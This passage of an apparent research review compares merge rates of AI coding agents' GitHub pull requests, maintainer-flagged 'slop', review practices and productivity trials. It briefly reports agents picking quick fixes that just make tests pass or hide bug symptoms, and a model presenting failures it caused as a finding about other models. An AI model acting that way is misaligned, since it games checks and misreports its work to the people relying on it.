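Most of the available counts come from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examines the 33,596 that went to projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They span 2,807 projects, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

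| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, bug fixes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 42% |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% | 64% |

Codex wrote two thirds of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects Codex. Excluding Codex's pull requests, the projects merged 51% of pull requests and about 46% of bug fixes. Merge rates also varied by task. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of attempts to make code faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found lower merge rates for complex work, although the differences between tasks shrank as projects matured.

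Codex's lead doesn't necessarily mean it wrote better code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) explain in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that Copilot's agent puts its work into a draft pull request, which the developer reviews once the agent has finished. A failed attempt therefore remains as an unmerged pull request. If Codex users more often reviewed the work before opening a pull request, many of Codex's failures would not have been counted.

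More popular projects merged a smaller share of AI pull requests. Peralta and colleagues counted only projects with at least 500 stars and left out pull requests that were still open. These projects merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61%. The equivalent figure for all projects with more than 100 stars is 76.8%, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). If both papers used the same version of the data, projects with between 100 and 500 stars merged about 85%. The three projects in METR's study all have thousands of stars, so 61% is the better figure to compare with METR's.

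*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* also gives a human baseline. Projects merged 82.8% of human pull requests and merged agents' pull requests about 93% as often. In METR's study, maintainers accepted passing AI patches only 55% as often as golden patches.

### Why these rates are higher than METR's

METR counted every issue that a model attempted. GitHub statistics include only work submitted as pull requests. Before submitting, a developer can give the agent only the jobs that suit it, discard bad results and correct the rest.

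The developer and the agent can also revise a pull request after submitting it, whereas METR's agents got no feedback. In Watanabe, Li and colleagues' comparison of Claude Code and human pull requests, 54.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests were merged without revision. If the same was true of those in the table, projects merged about 32% of the Claude Code pull requests as first submitted. That is close to the 37% of passing patches that METR's maintainers accepted, but the match is partly coincidence. Developers had already filtered the GitHub pull requests, which should raise the figure, and projects never looked at some of them, which should lower it.

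*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. Some of these probably come from project owners, who can merge whatever they like. An owner who glances at a patch before merging it may not notice that it duplicates an existing function. A merge therefore means that someone with authority was willing to accept the code, which is a lower standard than approval from a maintainer whom METR had paid to read it.

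Problems can also surface after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code. Their changes to agents' code more often fixed faults than adapted it to new needs, while the opposite was true of human code.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests and looked for the main reason each had failed. No human had engaged with 228 of them, and another 142 duplicated existing work. Automatic checks had failed in 99 cases, and only 34 pull requests were clearly wrong or incomplete. The researchers had no category for code that worked but was badly written, which METR's maintainers often complained about. Some of the pull requests that people ignored may have had this problem.

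These merge rates also predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in METR's study, because the data end in August 2025.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Since then, some maintainers have begun to label unwanted AI contributions as "slop", a word for low-value generated content. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests with this label, or with words like "slop" or "AI spam" in the title. Maintainers often add such words to the title when they close a pull request. The search produced 1,959 matches up to the end of July 2026. One researcher read them all and removed 173 false matches.

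The remaining 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors and went to just 76 of the 10,000 projects. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, together received 42% of them. The median affected project received four or five. Maintainers flagged very few before autumn 2025, but the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed above 320 in June and July. The spread of the word "slop" may explain part of that rise. The totals are a minimum, since other projects may reject the same kind of work without using the search terms.

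Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. They closed the others, half of them within about six hours. This merge rate isn't comparable to METR's figure, because maintainers mostly apply the label to work they have decided to reject. The study also doesn't count the AI-written pull requests that the same projects accepted, so it can't show what share of AI contributions are slop.

The reasons maintainers gave are more informative. The table lists the most common reasons, plus two about code that didn't work. A pull request can appear under more than one reason.

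| Maintainers' reason | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | 48 |
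| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Didn't fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests got no explanation, but only 439 went without one, about a quarter of the total. Most of those were in the two projects that received the most pull requests. Maintainers cited a broken policy or guideline, the author's profile or an AI-like appearance 428 times, and an incorrect fix or a failed build 106 times. So they often rejected these pull requests for reasons that don't depend on whether the fix worked. Click, for example, bans generative AI, so it would refuse even a patch that METR's maintainers would have merged.

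The flagged pull requests weren't unusually large. The median one had one commit (a saved set of changes) and altered two files. Raskin and colleagues point out that these medians match those in a 2014 study of 291 projects, which merged 85% of their pull requests. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests were linked to an issue. A maintainer therefore can't easily spot slop by its size or stated purpose, and has to take the time to read it or rely on shortcuts like the age of the author's account.

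Some sites that host open-source projects have responded with restrictions. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, or turn pull requests off. Codeberg has banned AI-generated contributions.

### One maintainer's experience

Maintainers of other projects have had better experiences. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he now receives involve AI. SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old library for building terminal emulators, the windows where people type commands.

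The first AI-written fixes de Icaza saw were in other people's copies of the project. They hid the symptoms of bugs without fixing the causes, and he thought they weren't worth merging. One person had apparently told an agent to fix every open issue, but never submitted the results. Over the past year, he writes, AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Users who once would have filed bug reports now send detailed pull requests, which he welcomes even when the code needs more work.

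AI-written code often needs more work. De Icaza finds that many agents still choose the quickest fix that makes a test pass, without considering the rest of the library. Before reading a patch line by line, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and they regularly find design flaws and changes that would break other people's programs. He then tells the contributor what to fix, or fixes it himself if the contributor has stopped responding.

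De Icaza's account is one person's impression of one library, and he gives no merge rate. He also can't know how many bad attempts his contributors threw away. But his account is from November 2026, more than a year after the release of the newest model METR tested, and it suggests that a typical first submission is now a useful draft that still needs a reviewer.

As a contributor himself, De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in its own product, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules. He argues that such rules punish honest contributors, and says his team will keep its fixes to itself.

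### Twice the pull requests at one company

Companies have more control over who submits code, and some keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

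The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Some of that growth may have had other causes, so the researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same month. They estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, though they are more confident that it raised output than they are in the size of the increase. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. All three of METR's projects were created before 2022.

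The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, didn't rise.

Flat revert rates are good evidence against a sudden increase in broken code, but they are little help in measuring the faults METR's maintainers complained of most. A company reverts a change when it causes trouble that someone notices. It is unlikely to revert a working patch for being verbose or copying an existing function, even if the patch makes the program harder to maintain years later.

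The merge rate is also weak evidence of quality, because the company changed how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more pull requests without comment. Late in the study, the company also began accepting some pull requests with only an AI review.

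One of the study's comparisons, which is closer to METR's question, looked at pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones went through no more rounds of human review than the others, but they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. This suggests that AI-written code was nearly as acceptable as other code when it reached a human reviewer. But by then an employee had usually prepared it, and an AI reviewer may have caught some of its faults, so the result doesn't measure how good the agent's first attempt was.

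Code review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. By June 2026, the number of review comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest.

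### More code but few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues traced the effect of AI tools through to finished software. They used GitHub activity and Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

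| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

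*G* = [*θA^ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and *σ* measures how easily extra input from that earlier stage can replace human effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* were 0.5, for illustration, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%, because human effort would become the bottleneck.

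This is the pattern you would expect if maintainers have to read and repair much of what agents write. But the difference between 2.5 and 1.3 is not a rejection rate, because the study can't separate review from the other human work between writing code and releasing it, such as deciding what to build. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a project that merges twice as many pull requests may still publish a new version once a month.

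The researchers also found that developers have published more new apps on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

Other measures of merged code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. The maintainers' reviews in METR's study and Goel, Steenhoek and Hu's work on unneeded edits are both reasons to check that assumption. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

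Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each pull request merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. By the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the core contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. The analysis covers only merged pull requests, so it can't show how many attempts the contributors discarded.

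### METR's second productivity trial

A randomised trial could avoid many of these problems, and METR began a second one in August 2025. Fifty-seven experienced open-source developers, including ten from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. As before, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

In February 2026, METR published the raw results. The ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results suggest a speed-up, though neither rules out that AI made no difference. The first trial had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

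METR called the data unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI, mainly because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

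The trial timed finished jobs, so it didn't directly measure how many of the agents' first attempts were acceptable. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR doesn't report whether the work was better with or without AI, so faster work may not have been as good.

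### Current models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested much newer models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. The people who would have to use the results judged them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work against a rubric of what Epoch AI expects from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

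In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work like coding than on work that required judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing in a pilot experiment too small a budget of text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

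In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest leaders. None met the standard for an employee.

This is some of the most recent evidence that a model can do much of a job and still not produce something its user would accept as is. It doesn't provide a merge rate for code, since coding is only one part of the test and a single organisation sets the standard. The test also gets harder as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A model could therefore learn to do several of these jobs properly and still fail every task left in the test.
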